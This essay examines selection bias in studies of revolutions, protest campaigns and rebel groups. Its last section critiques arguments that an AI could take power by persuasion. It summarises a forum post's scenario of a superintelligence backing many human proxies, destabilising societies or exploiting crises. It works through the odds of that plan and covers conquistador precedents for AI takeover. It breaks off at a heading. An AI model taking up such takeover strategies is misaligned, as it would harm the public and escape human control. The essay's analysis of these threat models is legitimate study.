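Both figures are correct. The first is the success rate of all bids, and the second is the rate among bids that had some chance of succeeding. But the second helps us judge a new bid only if we can tell in advance whether that bid has a chance. If the historian called the 600 bids hopeless because they failed badly, nobody could have applied that test before the bids failed.

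Excluding failures in hindsight can also create an apparent effect. In version A of the example, gifted orators made no difference, and 891 of the 990 failures had one. A historian who admires oratory might dismiss 600 of those 891 failures, arguing that the speaker was not gifted enough or the moment was wrong. Among the remaining bids, those with a gifted orator succeeded 9 times in 300, or 3%, and those without one still succeeded once in 100, so oratory seems to triple the chance of success.

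Exclusions should depend on facts known before the outcome, and ideally on a rule the researcher wrote down before looking at the results. A historian might exclude groups that had fewer than 20 members when they began, or that never tried to take control of a state. Excluding an uprising because the army was loyal is acceptable if the army was known to be loyal before the attempt. If the only evidence of its loyalty is that it crushed the uprising, the historian is using the outcome to choose the cases.

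Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet found a good way to choose cases for comparison in their 2012 book on environmental protest in the United States. Earlier studies had mostly looked at movements that existed. McAdam and Boudet looked at communities that were "at risk" of having one because somebody wanted to build a large energy project there. Such projects required an environmental impact statement whether or not anyone objected, so the statements identified communities without protest as well as those with it. They found 49 completed statements for new energy projects from 2004 to 2007 and drew 20 at random. They dropped three for lack of local newspaper records and added three Californian projects they already had data on. The final sample covered 20 communities in 12 states.

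### Studying every case in a small population

Researchers don't have to choose among failures if they can study all of them. Goertz and the political scientist Stephan Haggard have developed this approach, which they call "large-N qualitative analysis". The researcher defines a population small enough to study in full, counts how many cases fit a general claim, and then traces the causes within each case to check that the cases that fit do so for the reason given in the theory.

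*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, shows how much the close reading can matter. They asked whether nuclear threats can force another country to give something up, and identified 19 attempts. An initial count from an existing data set suggested that 10 had worked. They examined these 10 and concluded that none was a clear success for nuclear coercion. Some, for example, were attempts to deter an attack, which is easier than forcing a concession. Other scholars dispute their reading of the cases.

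This design starts from the proposed cause and follows every case to its outcome. Applied to bids for power, it would mean listing every bid that had a gifted orator and finding out what happened to each. That would give the success rate of bids with an orator, but not of bids without one.

Studying a whole population does not prevent selection bias if the outcome affects which cases count as part of it. Dale Copeland's 2015 book on trade and war covers 40 crises and wars among the great powers between 1790 and 1991, and finds that economic interdependence played a moderate or strong part in 30 of them. Copeland also uses these cases to question whether democracy keeps the peace. Goertz objects that the list leaves out the most important evidence on that question, which is pairs of democracies on such good terms that they never had a crisis.

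The amount of work also limits how many cases a study can compare. Janet Lewis could study all 16 groups that set out to become rebels in Uganda because she confined herself to one country. Haggard and Robert Kaufman covered more than 70 transitions to democracy, but gave most of them no more than two pages each. Nobody could study 1,000 bids for power in enough depth to judge the quality of the speakers.

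### Sampling the failures

When there are too many failures to study, researchers can keep all the successes and take a random sample of the failures. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study and use it for rare diseases. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended it to political scientists. Their example was a data set with one entry for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War, and 1,042 of its 303,814 entries (0.34%) were wars. They argued that by studying all the wars and a tiny fraction of the peaceful entries, a researcher could save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data and spend the money on better measurements.

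Case-control sampling selects on the dependent variable, as King and Zeng acknowledge. It works because the sample includes both successes and failures, and because the researcher knows how much more likely a success was to be sampled than a failure.

Version B of the 1,000 bids, in which orators really do help, shows how the method works. A historian takes all 10 successes and 20 of the 990 failures at random. Since 10% of the failures had an orator, the sample should contain about 2 failures with one and 18 without:

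| | Gifted orator | No gifted orator |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the sample | 9 | 1 |
| Failures in the sample | 2 | 18 |
| Success rate in the sample | 82% | 5.3% |
| True success rate | 8.3% | 0.11% |

The success rates in the sample are far too high, because the historian kept every success and only about 1 failure in 50. But the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with an orator by the odds without one, is correct. It is (9 / 2) / (1 / 18) = 81 in the sample and (9 / 99) / (1 / 891) = 81 among all 1,000 bids. The two match because sampling divided the number of failures with an orator and the number without one by the same factor, 49.5, which cancels out of the ratio.

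To recover the true rates, the historian has to know the base rate. Logistic regression, the usual statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not, describes the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus an effect for each condition:

ln(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × orator

Here "orator" is 1 if the bid had one and 0 if it did not. The sample gives b₁ = ln 81 = 4.39, which needs no correction, and b₀ = ln(1/18) = −2.89, which is too high. Let τ be the share of successes in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. King and Zeng's "prior correction", which they took over from earlier work in epidemiology and econometrics, is:

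corrected b₀ = b₀ − ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

In the example, τ is 0.01 and ȳ is 10/30. The expression in square brackets is 99 × 0.5 = 49.5, and its logarithm is 3.90. The corrected constant is −6.79, which gives the true odds without an orator, 1 to 891. Multiplying by 81 gives the true odds with an orator, 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.3%.

Weighting gives the same answer here. Each failure in the sample represents 49.5 failures in the population, so the 2 with an orator represent 99 and the 18 without represent 891. King and Zeng usually prefer weighting, if the researcher also corrects the standard errors, because it works better when the statistical model is slightly wrong.

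A real sample would rarely be this tidy. With 20 random failures, there is about a 12% chance that none had an orator, in which case the historian could not calculate the odds ratio. If only one had an orator, the corrected success rate with an orator would be 15%, and if four did, it would be 4.3%. With 50 failures, the chance of finding no orators would be less than 1%.

Adding more failures soon helps little, though. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to 1,017 with 20 failures, and still from about 10 to 646 with all 990. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only one success without an orator, and adding failures can't reduce that uncertainty. King and Zeng therefore advise researchers to collect all the successes they can find, and seldom more than two to five failures for each. They suggest starting with equal numbers and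 adding random failures until the estimates are precise enough.

The failures also have to come from the same kind of source as the successes. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also sought medical care and had the right tests, so the comparison would mix up the causes of cancer with the causes of going to hospital. A historian who took the successes from general histories and the failures from a collection of political speeches would make a similar mistake. If failed bids with an orator were twice as likely as other failures to get into the sample, the estimated odds ratio would fall from 81 to about 40. Failures that left no records cause the same problem, and a larger sample would not help.

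King and Zeng proposed a second correction because logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples, even without any selection of cases. By their rough approximation for a simple case, a study of 1,000 bids with 10 successes would underestimate the odds of success by about 5%. This correction became popular with political scientists, but *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, a set of university teaching notes, warns that it may not be the best method. The warning does not apply to the correction for sampling.

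The sampling correction is accurate only if the base rate, τ, is accurate. King and Zeng thought the base rate was easy to find for wars, since anyone can count countries. They criticized studies that kept only politically relevant pairs of countries and then drew conclusions about all pairs. In their view, restricting the population is legitimate but changes the question. It also changes τ. If the historian justifiably excluded 600 of the 990 failures, removing the same proportion of those with orators as of those without, the success rate with an orator would be 18.8% instead of 8.3%.

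No one has a complete count of bids for power. King and Zeng adapted their method for cases where the researcher knows only that the base rate lies within some range. Suppose that historians have found all 10 successes but know only that there were between 1,000 and 5,000 bids. If 10% of the failures had an orator, the success rate with an orator would lie between 1.8% and 8.3%, but the odds ratio would still be about 81.

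## What did research find once failures were counted?

Five well-known studies compared movements that succeeded with movements that failed. Together they suggest that organisation and popular support often help a movement but are seldom enough to defeat a government that the army and other powerful groups still support. But most of these studies count only movements that had already grown large, so they offer little evidence about what helps a movement survive its first months.

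The studies are by Timothy Wickham-Crowley, on guerrillas in Latin America; William Gamson, on American protest groups; Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, on violent and nonviolent campaigns; Mark Beissinger, on revolutions around the world; and Janet Lewis, on rebel groups in Uganda. Their results are hard to compare directly because each study uses a different entry threshold (the point at which a movement starts to count) and a different definition of success.

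| Study | Population | Entry threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickham-Crowley (1992) | Latin American guerrilla movements, 1956–1990 | Being a "major" movement | Two took power |
| Gamson (1975) | 53 American groups, 1800–1945 | Trying to mobilise people against an opponent | About half won benefits for their supporters |
| Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) | 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or free a territory, 1900–2006 | Mass action | 53% of nonviolent and 26% of violent campaigns succeeded |
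| Beissinger (2022) | Revolutionary episodes, 1900–2014 | Mass mobilisation against the regime | Success became more common |
| Lewis (2020) | 16 rebel groups in Uganda since 1986 | A command structure and a plan for a first attack | Four became a serious threat, and none took power |

### Guerrillas in Latin America

Only two of the guerrilla movements took power, in Cuba in 1959 and in Nicaragua in 1979. Both had strong peasant support and a capable fighting force, and a historian who studied only these two might have concluded that those factors were enough to explain success. In *Guerrillas and revolution in Latin America*, Wickham-Crowley also looked at countries where guerrillas lost or never became strong.

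The difference lay largely in the kind of government they faced. Cuba and Nicaragua were both what Wickham-Crowley called patrimonial praetorian regimes, or "mafiacracies", in which a dictator ran the state and the army as personal property. Chamberlain (2007), a reader's notes on the book, quotes its conclusions at length, and they can be arranged in a table:

| | Personal dictatorship | Stronger regime |
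|---|---|---|
| Guerrillas with strong peasant support | Both fell | None fell |
| Weakly supported guerrillas, or none | None of 5 fell | None fell |

The guerrillas in the top right cell are the most informative failures. They had won over many peasants but faced an elected government or a military that ruled collectively, and they lost or reached a stalemate. The five dictatorships that survived did not face strong guerrillas. They were Nicaragua between 1958 and 1963, Haiti, Panama under Manuel Noriega, and Paraguay, which is counted twice.

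Wickham-Crowley argues that personal dictators were vulnerable because they had few social groups to rely on. Once guerrillas became a serious threat, they could ally with more moderate opponents from other classes, and the United States then tended to withdraw its support from the dictator. American support mattered less than the two successes might suggest, since some of the stronger regimes lost it and survived.

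Two successes are not much evidence for an explanation with this many parts. Suppose guerrilla strength made no difference, and two of the seven personal dictatorships were going to fall anyway. The probability that those would be the two with strong guerrillas is 2/7 × 1/6, or about 5%. This is some evidence that strength mattered, but a dictator's weakness could also have strengthened the guerrillas, because peasants may be more willing to join them when he already seems to be losing.

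Revolutionaries of the time also generalized from a single success. *Two "Waves" of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America, 1956–1990* (Wickham-Crowley, 2013) describes how Castro's victory set off imitations across the region in less than a year. The imitators adopted the "foco" model, in which a small band of fighters starts a revolution from the countryside. But most of them did not face a government like Batista's, and they failed repeatedly.

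One of the failures offers a rough test of how much leadership matters. Che Guevara, a commander in the Cuban victory, died in Bolivia in 1967 while trying to start another revolution. His ability and experience had presumably not declined much in eight years, but almost everything else was different. The larger movements of the 1970s relied on years of organising under regimes that allowed little legal opposition. Most of these also faded, because the military crushed them or elections became more competitive.

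Wickham-Crowley's comparison leaves out the smallest failures. Larson and Lewis (2014), in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*, quote his explanation that most of the guerrilla movements of the 1960s "died an early death" and left too few traces for close analysis. The failures he compares are therefore mainly movements that lasted long enough for somebody to write about them, and countries where no significant movement appeared.

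### Protest groups in the United States

Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* covered groups with a much wider range of aims. He compiled a long list of groups from historical works and sampled it at random, so a famous group was no more likely to be selected than an obscure one on the list. A group qualified if it was trying to mobilise people who were not yet organised against an opponent outside their ranks, such as an employer or a government.

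He used two measures of success: whether the group's supporters gained new advantages, such as higher wages or a change in the law, and whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of its supporters. Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson counted this acceptance as a success even if the group achieved none of its policy goals.

About half of the groups Gamson studied won new advantages, a far higher success rate than that of the Latin American guerrillas. But most of these groups were not trying to take power. The groups whose aims were most similar to taking power, those that wanted to displace their opponents rather than win something from them, rarely succeeded.

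When failures were compared with successes, groups with a central leadership and a bureaucratic structure (written rules and defined jobs) did better than looser ones. Selva-Radov, in *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?*, attributes this advantage to their ability to stay united and form coalitions. This is evidence that the ability to run an organisation matters, which is a different skill from persuading a crowd.

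Jack Goldstone challenged the finding in 1980 in *The Weakness of Organization*, a new analysis of Gamson's data. He argued that organisation and tactics made little difference once he set apart the groups that wanted to displace their opponents. Nearly all the other groups eventually succeeded, and they tended to do so during national crises such as wars and depressions. On this reading, a crisis might explain why a well-organised group won when it did.

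Gamson also found that groups that used violence did better on average. He thought the violence was partly a symptom of success, because groups were more likely to fight when they were already strong and their opponents were vulnerable. Chenoweth and Stephan later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but they were studying attempts to overthrow governments or free territories.

### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

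Chenoweth began the research expecting violence to work better. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), a workshop led her to consider proving it. She and Stephan spent two years collecting data on the 323 campaigns, and Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, including who took part and how strong the state was.

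The two researchers chose campaigns by what they demanded. According to Commons Library, all of the campaigns had "maximalist" aims, such as overthrowing a government or winning independence, and a campaign succeeded only if it fully achieved its stated goals. The Gazette wrongly describes the data as covering campaigns that "resulted in the overthrow of a government or in territorial liberation", which would leave no variation in outcome.

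Waging Nonviolence reports success rates of 53% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. Peaceful movements might succeed more often because they appear in countries where any movement would have a better chance. Levine's notes on the 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* record that nonviolence still raised the odds of success when the analysis held other factors constant. This partly addresses the concern, but the analysis could adjust only for factors that the researchers measured. A movement may take up arms because its members can see that peaceful protest has no chance, and no data set records that judgement well.

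The proposed explanation, as Harvard Kennedy School summarises it, is that successful movements have diverse participants who keep up their efforts over time, get supporters of the regime to change sides, and use varied tactics that can withstand repression without turning violent. Organisers can influence all of this to some extent, but they have less control over whether soldiers and officials are willing to change sides.

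Chenoweth is also known for the "3.5% rule", which says that nonviolent campaigns hardly ever fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. Armitage points out in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change* that Bahrain is an exception and that most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. That level of participation is therefore nearly sufficient for success but not necessary. It may also do little to cause success. People are more willing to join a protest when the government seems about to fall, so a huge crowd can be a result of approaching success.

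Missing failures could affect the comparison between violence and nonviolence. A peaceful campaign that the police break up in its first week may never become a mass action, and so never enter the data. Out of every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded. If another 104 failed unnoticed for every 100 recorded, the success rate would be 53 in 204, or 26%, and the advantage over violence would disappear. This assumes that the record of violent campaigns is complete, which is unlikely.

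The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. Armitage reports that Chenoweth, in her later work, found that it was highest in the 1990s. *Pillars of Protest*, a report for Norway's development agency, Norad, finds that pro-democracy campaigns have become more common while their success rate has started to decline. It still lists a nonviolent strategy among the features that make success more likely, along with large numbers, varied tactics, participants from different social groups, and the backing of existing organisations.

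The success rate may have fallen because governments became better at dealing with peaceful protest, or because weaker campaigns are starting more often. Better records could also explain some of the fall. Suppose that researchers recorded 100 campaigns in one decade, of which 50 succeeded, and missed another 40 that failed. If a later decade had the same outcomes but researchers recorded every failure, the recorded success rate would fall from 50% to 36%. Researchers can test for this by counting only campaigns above a fixed size in every decade.

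### Does a revolution need a weak state?

In *The Revolutionary City*, Beissinger collected revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014 and coded each one's location, its participants' tactics and goals, and its outcome. Because an episode can end in failure, the concept is closer to Tilly's revolutionary situation than to Skocpol's social revolution. Beissinger elsewhere calls revolution in this sense "mass-mobilized regime-change from below", so a conspiracy that never attracted a mass following does not count.

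Such episodes have become more frequent. Grinin and Grinin give an earlier version of Beissinger's figures:

| Period | New episodes per year | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1949 | 2.44 | 122 |
| 1950–1984 | 2.80 | 98 |
| 1985–2014 | 4.10 | 123 |

The total, calculated here from the yearly averages, is about 343 episodes. Without the collapse of communism, the last average is 3.47, so about 19 episodes were part of it. Those episodes are not independent cases, because a success in one communist country encouraged people in the next. The number of countries also grew greatly over the century, so the chance of a revolution in any one country may not have risen as much as the total.

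The state-weakness explanation, which inspired much of this debate, lost support. In a later paper, *Location and Rebellion*, Beissinger asks whether state weakness produces revolution at all. He notes that much of the literature says it does, and the weaknesses he lists include the main elements of Skocpol's account.

The findings in Beissinger's book give a reason for doubt. He looked for conditions that make an episode more or less probable, rather than assuming causes in advance. According to a review in International Policy Digest, social revolutions are associated with inequality, poverty and underdevelopment, but what Beissinger calls "urban civic" revolutions are not. In these, large crowds gather in cities to remove a repressive or corrupt government, usually without an army of their own. In his account, rebels near the centre of power can disrupt the government more but are also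 more exposed to repression.

This does not refute Skocpol's theory, which she limited to agrarian states. It also concerns why revolutions break out, and the conditions that start a revolution may differ from those that let it succeed. For example, a state can be strong enough that nobody expects a revolt and still fall quickly if its soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

In an interview with Laczó (2022), *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, Beissinger says that revolutions have succeeded more often in recent times. Both this and Chenoweth's finding of a decline can be right, because Beissinger's data end in 2014 and include armed revolts, which have become a smaller share of the total. Suppose unarmed revolts succeed 53% of the time and armed ones 26%. If the unarmed share rises from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate rises from 31% to 42%. Even if both kinds then became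 5 percentage points less likely to succeed, the overall rate would be 37%, still above the original 31%.

### Rebel groups that ended within weeks

Lewis started counting much earlier in the life of a movement. She looked for every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, when President Yoweri Museveni seized power. Larson and Lewis count a group once it has a command structure and plans for a first act of violence. They call it viable if it then keeps a base in Uganda, with at least 100 troops, for at least three months, and they report that other cut-offs give similar results.

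Small secret groups leave few documents, so most of the evidence had to come from people. Uganda has an amnesty for rebels who give up violence, which allowed surviving members to speak freely. Lewis interviewed them, along with intelligence officials, soldiers who had fought the groups, and villagers who had lived near them.

Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins*, identified 16 rebel groups in Uganda. Four became viable, including the best known, the Lord's Resistance Army, which fought for about two decades. The other 12 could not hold a base there for more than a month or two before the government destroyed them or drove them across a border. None of the 16 took power. Museveni had won power as a rebel leader just before the period Lewis studied, so a count that began a few years earlier would include at least one success.

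Lewis found that the main danger to a new rebel group was that someone would tell the government where it was. Even a weak state can destroy a few dozen lightly armed people once it knows their names and location. New rebels therefore needed local people's silence more than food or recruits, and they tried to get it through persuasion. The Lord's Resistance Army later became notorious for its cruelty, but at first it used songs and friendly conversation. Other groups won small, easy victories over government forces, which people then talked about.

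Whether this worked depended heavily on the audience. In *Civilians*, a chapter of the same book, Lewis (2020) shows that groups formed in both ethnically mixed and ethnically uniform areas, but only those in uniform areas became viable. She argues that people judge rumours about rebels by what they hear from relatives, and that family networks in uniform areas spread favourable rumours more effectively. Close comparisons of two pairs of groups and a field experiment on how rumours spread gave this explanation some support. Because the study covers only four viable groups in one country, the explanation remains a hypothesis for other places.

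Counting failures weakened support for the explanation that ethnic grievances start rebellions. *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, an article by Lewis, reports that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when the Ugandan groups first formed but mattered afterwards. Rebels started groups in many kinds of areas, but the four that survived all began in ethnically uniform ones, where people were less likely to inform on them. A researcher who saw only those four might reasonably conclude that shared ethnic grievances had caused them to rebel.

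In *How Rebellion Begins*, Lewis (2012) still gives state weakness a large role, but defines it by what a government knows rather than by its money or soldiers. She argues that a secret group is easy to start in a state that can barely monitor its territory outside the capital. Where the government has good sources in the villages, potential rebels expect to be caught, and most never try. The success rate of actual attempts is therefore likely to be higher than it would be if people made attempts everywhere.

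### How far do unseen failures lower the success rate?

Most of the groups Lewis found are missing from the data other scholars use. The Correlates of War data set includes only the LRA, and it dates the start of that conflict to 1993, five years after the group formed. A more detailed data set, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (UCDP/PRIO), includes seven of the 16. It requires at least 25 recorded battle deaths in a calendar year, and many groups end before they have killed or lost that many people.

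Uganda does not seem to be unusual. Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and Gjerløw notes in a review that only 32% of them appear in UCDP/PRIO. Lewis also reviewed 189 statistical articles on civil conflict in ten leading journals and found that 147 (78%) relied on one of four data sets with similar omissions.

If every success is on record and only failures are missing, the correction is simple:

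true success rate = recorded success rate × share of attempts on record

The table applies this to the 26% success rate of violent campaigns, using Lewis's figures for the share on record:

| Share of attempts on record | Where the share comes from | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No missing failures | 26% |
| 44% | Ugandan groups in UCDP/PRIO | 11% |
| 32% | Central and eastern African groups in UCDP/PRIO | 8.3% |
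| 6% | Ugandan groups in Correlates of War | 1.6% |

The calculation shows that a success rate of one in four among large campaigns is compatible with a rate below one in ten among all the groups that set out to fight. It does not estimate the true rate. Chenoweth and Stephan used their own data and counted campaigns, several of which may have involved more than one armed group. Africa's share of unrecorded groups may also differ from that of other regions.

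Counting failures also changes the earlier comparison with nonviolence. If the true success rate of violent attempts were 8.3%, nonviolent campaigns would have the same rate only if about 537 failures had gone unrecorded for every 100 recorded campaigns. Missing failures could therefore make the advantage of nonviolence look too small or too large, depending on which kind of movement more often fails without being recorded.

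### Why a useful condition can look useless

A size threshold can also hide the causes that help a movement reach it. Suppose 1,000 groups form, and half of them have a persuasive leader. Groups with such a leader have a 20% chance of growing large enough to enter the data, compared with 4% for the rest. Of the groups that enter the data, one in ten takes power, whether or not it has a persuasive leader.

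| | Persuasive leader | No persuasive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that form | 500 | 500 |
| Groups that reach the threshold | 100 | 20 |
| Groups that take power | 10 | 2 |
| Success rate among recorded groups | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate among all groups | 2% | 0.4% |

A researcher who used only the recorded groups would conclude that persuasive leaders do not help, even though they make success five times as likely. This would happen even though the data include 108 failures, because they omit the failed groups that stayed small, 400 with a persuasive leader and 480 without one.

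A persuasive leader could even seem to do harm. Groups without one may reach the threshold mainly where the government is very weak, which would also help them take power later. If 4 of the 20 recorded groups without such a leader took power instead of 2, their success rate would be 20%, compared with 10% for recorded groups with one. Among all groups, however, 2% of those with such a leader would succeed, compared with 0.8% of those without. Truncation can produce the same kind of false trade-off among winners.

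By contrast, a study of large movements will show the full effect of a condition that matters only in the final stage, as army defections would if they decide which large movements win. This may partly explain why Wickham-Crowley emphasises regime type and Chenoweth and Stephan emphasise changes of loyalty, while Lewis, whose study starts at the earliest stage, emphasises rumours and secrecy. They may all be right about different stages.

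Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives a new group's overall chance of taking power. In Uganda, 4 of 16 groups became viable. If viable groups then took power as often as the violent campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data, a new group's chance would be 0.25 × 0.26, or 6.5%. The true figure for Uganda was probably lower, since none of the four took power, but four cases are too few to tell. A researcher studying what a leader contributes needs to estimate the effect at each stage, because a leader who is good at keeping a small group together may be no help in negotiating with generals.

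### Historians' accounts are also a selected sample

Even a complete list of attempts would not remove the problem, because researchers usually depend on historians to describe the attempts. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, pointed out that political scientists had paid almost no attention to how they chose these histories. Historians' accounts of the same events differ in substance and in underlying theory. A scholar who believes that revolutions come from weak states will tend to find the historians who emphasise weak states more convincing, and can then use their books as evidence for the theory.

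Broadstreet's *The Problem of History Revisited* describes the surviving evidence that historians work from as incomplete and almost certainly unrepresentative. Social scientists therefore face selection as well as uncertainty, because they have to decide which interpretation to trust without seeing what all the interpretations left out.

This matters especially for qualities such as charisma, which historians often judge after they know the outcome. Biographers study a winner's early speeches for signs of genius, while a loser who spoke just as well may appear in the records as a crank. Suppose that half of 1,000 leaders are gifted speakers, that the gift makes no difference, and that 10 of the leaders take power. Historians recognise the gift in every winner who has it, but in only one in five of the losers:

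| | Described as gifted | Not described as gifted |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 5 | 5 |
| Failed | 99 | 891 |
| Success rate | 4.8% | 0.56% |

Leaders with a reputation for oratory now seem more than eight times as likely to succeed, even though the researcher has counted every failure. Adding cases cannot correct this, because the error is in the descriptions. Researchers could reduce this error by judging speakers only on evidence from before the outcome, such as attendance at their early meetings or reports by police informers, and by having people rate the speeches without knowing who won. They can also code the same events from accounts by historians who disagree, and check whether the result holds for each account.

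## Do arguments about AI persuasion rest on successes alone?

Writers who argue that an AI could gain power through persuasion mostly cite people who won, such as Lenin, Hitler and Hernán Cortés, and say little about people who lost. They use these cases to argue that such a rise to power is possible, that it is likely, and that persuasive skill caused it. Successes alone can show only that it is possible, unless good records of a particular case also show what caused it.

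### "If he could do it"

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, grew out of an argument between the writer and a friend, who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, power is hard to seize because many people already compete for it, just as easy profits are rare in an efficient market because other traders have already taken them. The friend added that societies adapt. A hacker can take over a computer in a moment, but people notice when something strange is happening and push back.

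The writer replied by pointing to Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte: "if he could do it so can an ASI!" An ASI is an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the writer's scenario, it would pick one or more human proxies and help them take over a nation.

The post then answers two objections. The first is that even dictators depended on other people and never fully took over. The writer thinks they had enough power for an AI's purposes, since Stalin could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb. The second is that these men were lucky to live in times that suited them. The writer accepts that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, but says an AI could also wait, deliberately destabilise a society, or exploit a crisis that AI had caused, such as mass unemployment. The writer concedes that "most with such ambitions fail", and proposes that an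 AI back many proxies and give more help to those who make progress.

The examples show that people from outside the ruling elite can come to rule great powers. But the argument also needs a proxy who keeps doing what somebody else wants after taking power, and two of the three examples suggest this is difficult. The German government helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917 because it hoped he would take Russia out of the war. He did, but he also encouraged revolution in Germany. In January 1933 the conservative politician Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor, expecting to control him, but soon lost all influence. The writer suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but a hidden adviser would also have to control the dictator.

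The examples do not refute the friend, who said "mostly". A market can be mostly efficient even if a few investors make fortunes. The post concludes that the market for power has not been robust to "political geniuses during trying times", but it doesn't count the geniuses who failed in such times.

Some of the post's other evidence has the same gap. It cites "AI psychosis", a term for delusions that some people develop while talking to chatbots, to show that existing AIs can manipulate people. These cases show that it can happen, but to find out how often, we would have to compare their number with the total number of chatbot users, which the post puts at almost a billion. The writer is more careful about religion, noting that converts are hard to win and that most religions grow through births, conquest or adoption by a state.

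### Ambition among winners and losers

The writer also argues that conscious political ambition on Lenin's or Hitler's scale is rare in general but much more common among dictators, and that this is evidence that dictators steered themselves to power. But this compares dictators with everyone else, including the millions who never wanted to rule, rather than with people who tried to take power and failed.

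In an invented example, 1% of 10 million adults have this kind of ambition, and they make 900 of the 1,000 bids for power.

| | With the ambition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Bids for power | 900 | 100 |
| Successful bids | 9 | 1 |
| Successes per million adults | 90 | 0.1 |
| Success rate per bid | 1% | 1% |

Nine of the 10 winners are ambitious, compared with 1% of all adults, so an ambitious adult is about 890 times as likely to gain power as an unambitious one. But ambition has this effect only because it makes people try. Among those who try, ambitious people have the same chance of success as others.

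The writer is therefore right that people do not gain power at random. But the ambition of dictators is not evidence that an ambitious person can reliably make a bid for power succeed. An AI that backs a proxy has already decided to try, so the only relevant figure is the share of bids that succeed.

### Backing many proxies and waiting for a crisis

Backing many proxies is the post's best answer to the problem of failures, because it accepts that most attempts fail. If each proxy has an independent chance p of taking power, the chance that at least one of n proxies succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how much this depends on p:

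| Chance per proxy | With 100 proxies | With 300 proxies | Proxies needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | about 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | about 23,000 |

Whether the plan is practical therefore depends on the base rate of success, which nobody can estimate from successes like Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. An AI's help might raise a proxy's chances well above that rate, but we would still need to know how low the rate was.

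The formula also assumes that each proxy's chance of success is independent of the others'. If success depends on conditions at the time, proxies will tend to fail together. Suppose each bid has a 20% chance of success in one year out of 20 and no chance in the other 19. The average is still 1%, but an AI that backed 100 proxies in a randomly chosen year would have only about a 5% chance of any success, and adding more proxies would hardly help.

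In that case waiting is the better strategy, as the writer suggests. If good years come at random, an AI that backed 100 proxies every year would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 years. But resistance, which the friend raised, would lower those odds. If there were a 20% chance each year that people discovered the plan and stopped it for good, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would be only about 21%. Backing many proxies would probably make discovery more likely, since any one of them could give the plan away.

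Lenin is a poor guide to how well waiting works, because we remember him as a man whose opportunity came. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that older people like himself might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell less than two months later. To judge waiting as a strategy, we would also have to count the revolutionaries who waited just as patiently and died in exile.

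Some of the comments under the post support the friend. One commenter thought that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, so it would be spread more evenly. Another expected superhuman persuasion to come long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has already shaped human minds heavily for persuasion. Even in this discussion, the examples of extraordinary persuaders were successes: the cult leader Charles Manson, and Daryl Davis, who talked members of the Ku Klux Klan into leaving.

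### Small forces that conquered empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo made a more detailed argument from history. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he ruled the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. This suggested to him that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

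He explained his model in a June 2020 talk, transcribed as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Military takeover, he said, is a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A would-be ruler can start small and defeat rivals one at a time, gaining new allies for the next battle with each victory.

Kokotajlo reviewed the LessWrong version of the post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, in 2021. Many people he respected seemed to believe that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over, and he thought the post had contributed by offering the conquistadors as counterexamples, which is a sound use of successes.

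But the review also uses the argument to question a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which it says gave "a mere 40%" chance of a takeover by an AI that had already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who thought a takeover required overwhelming strength might reasonably raise their estimate after learning about the conquests. But the conquests cannot show whether 40% is too low, because that depends on how often small forces with similar advantages failed.

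The argument still circulates. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, links to the post, as does a March 2026 essay on economic efficiency and political autonomy.

### How often did the conquistadors fail?

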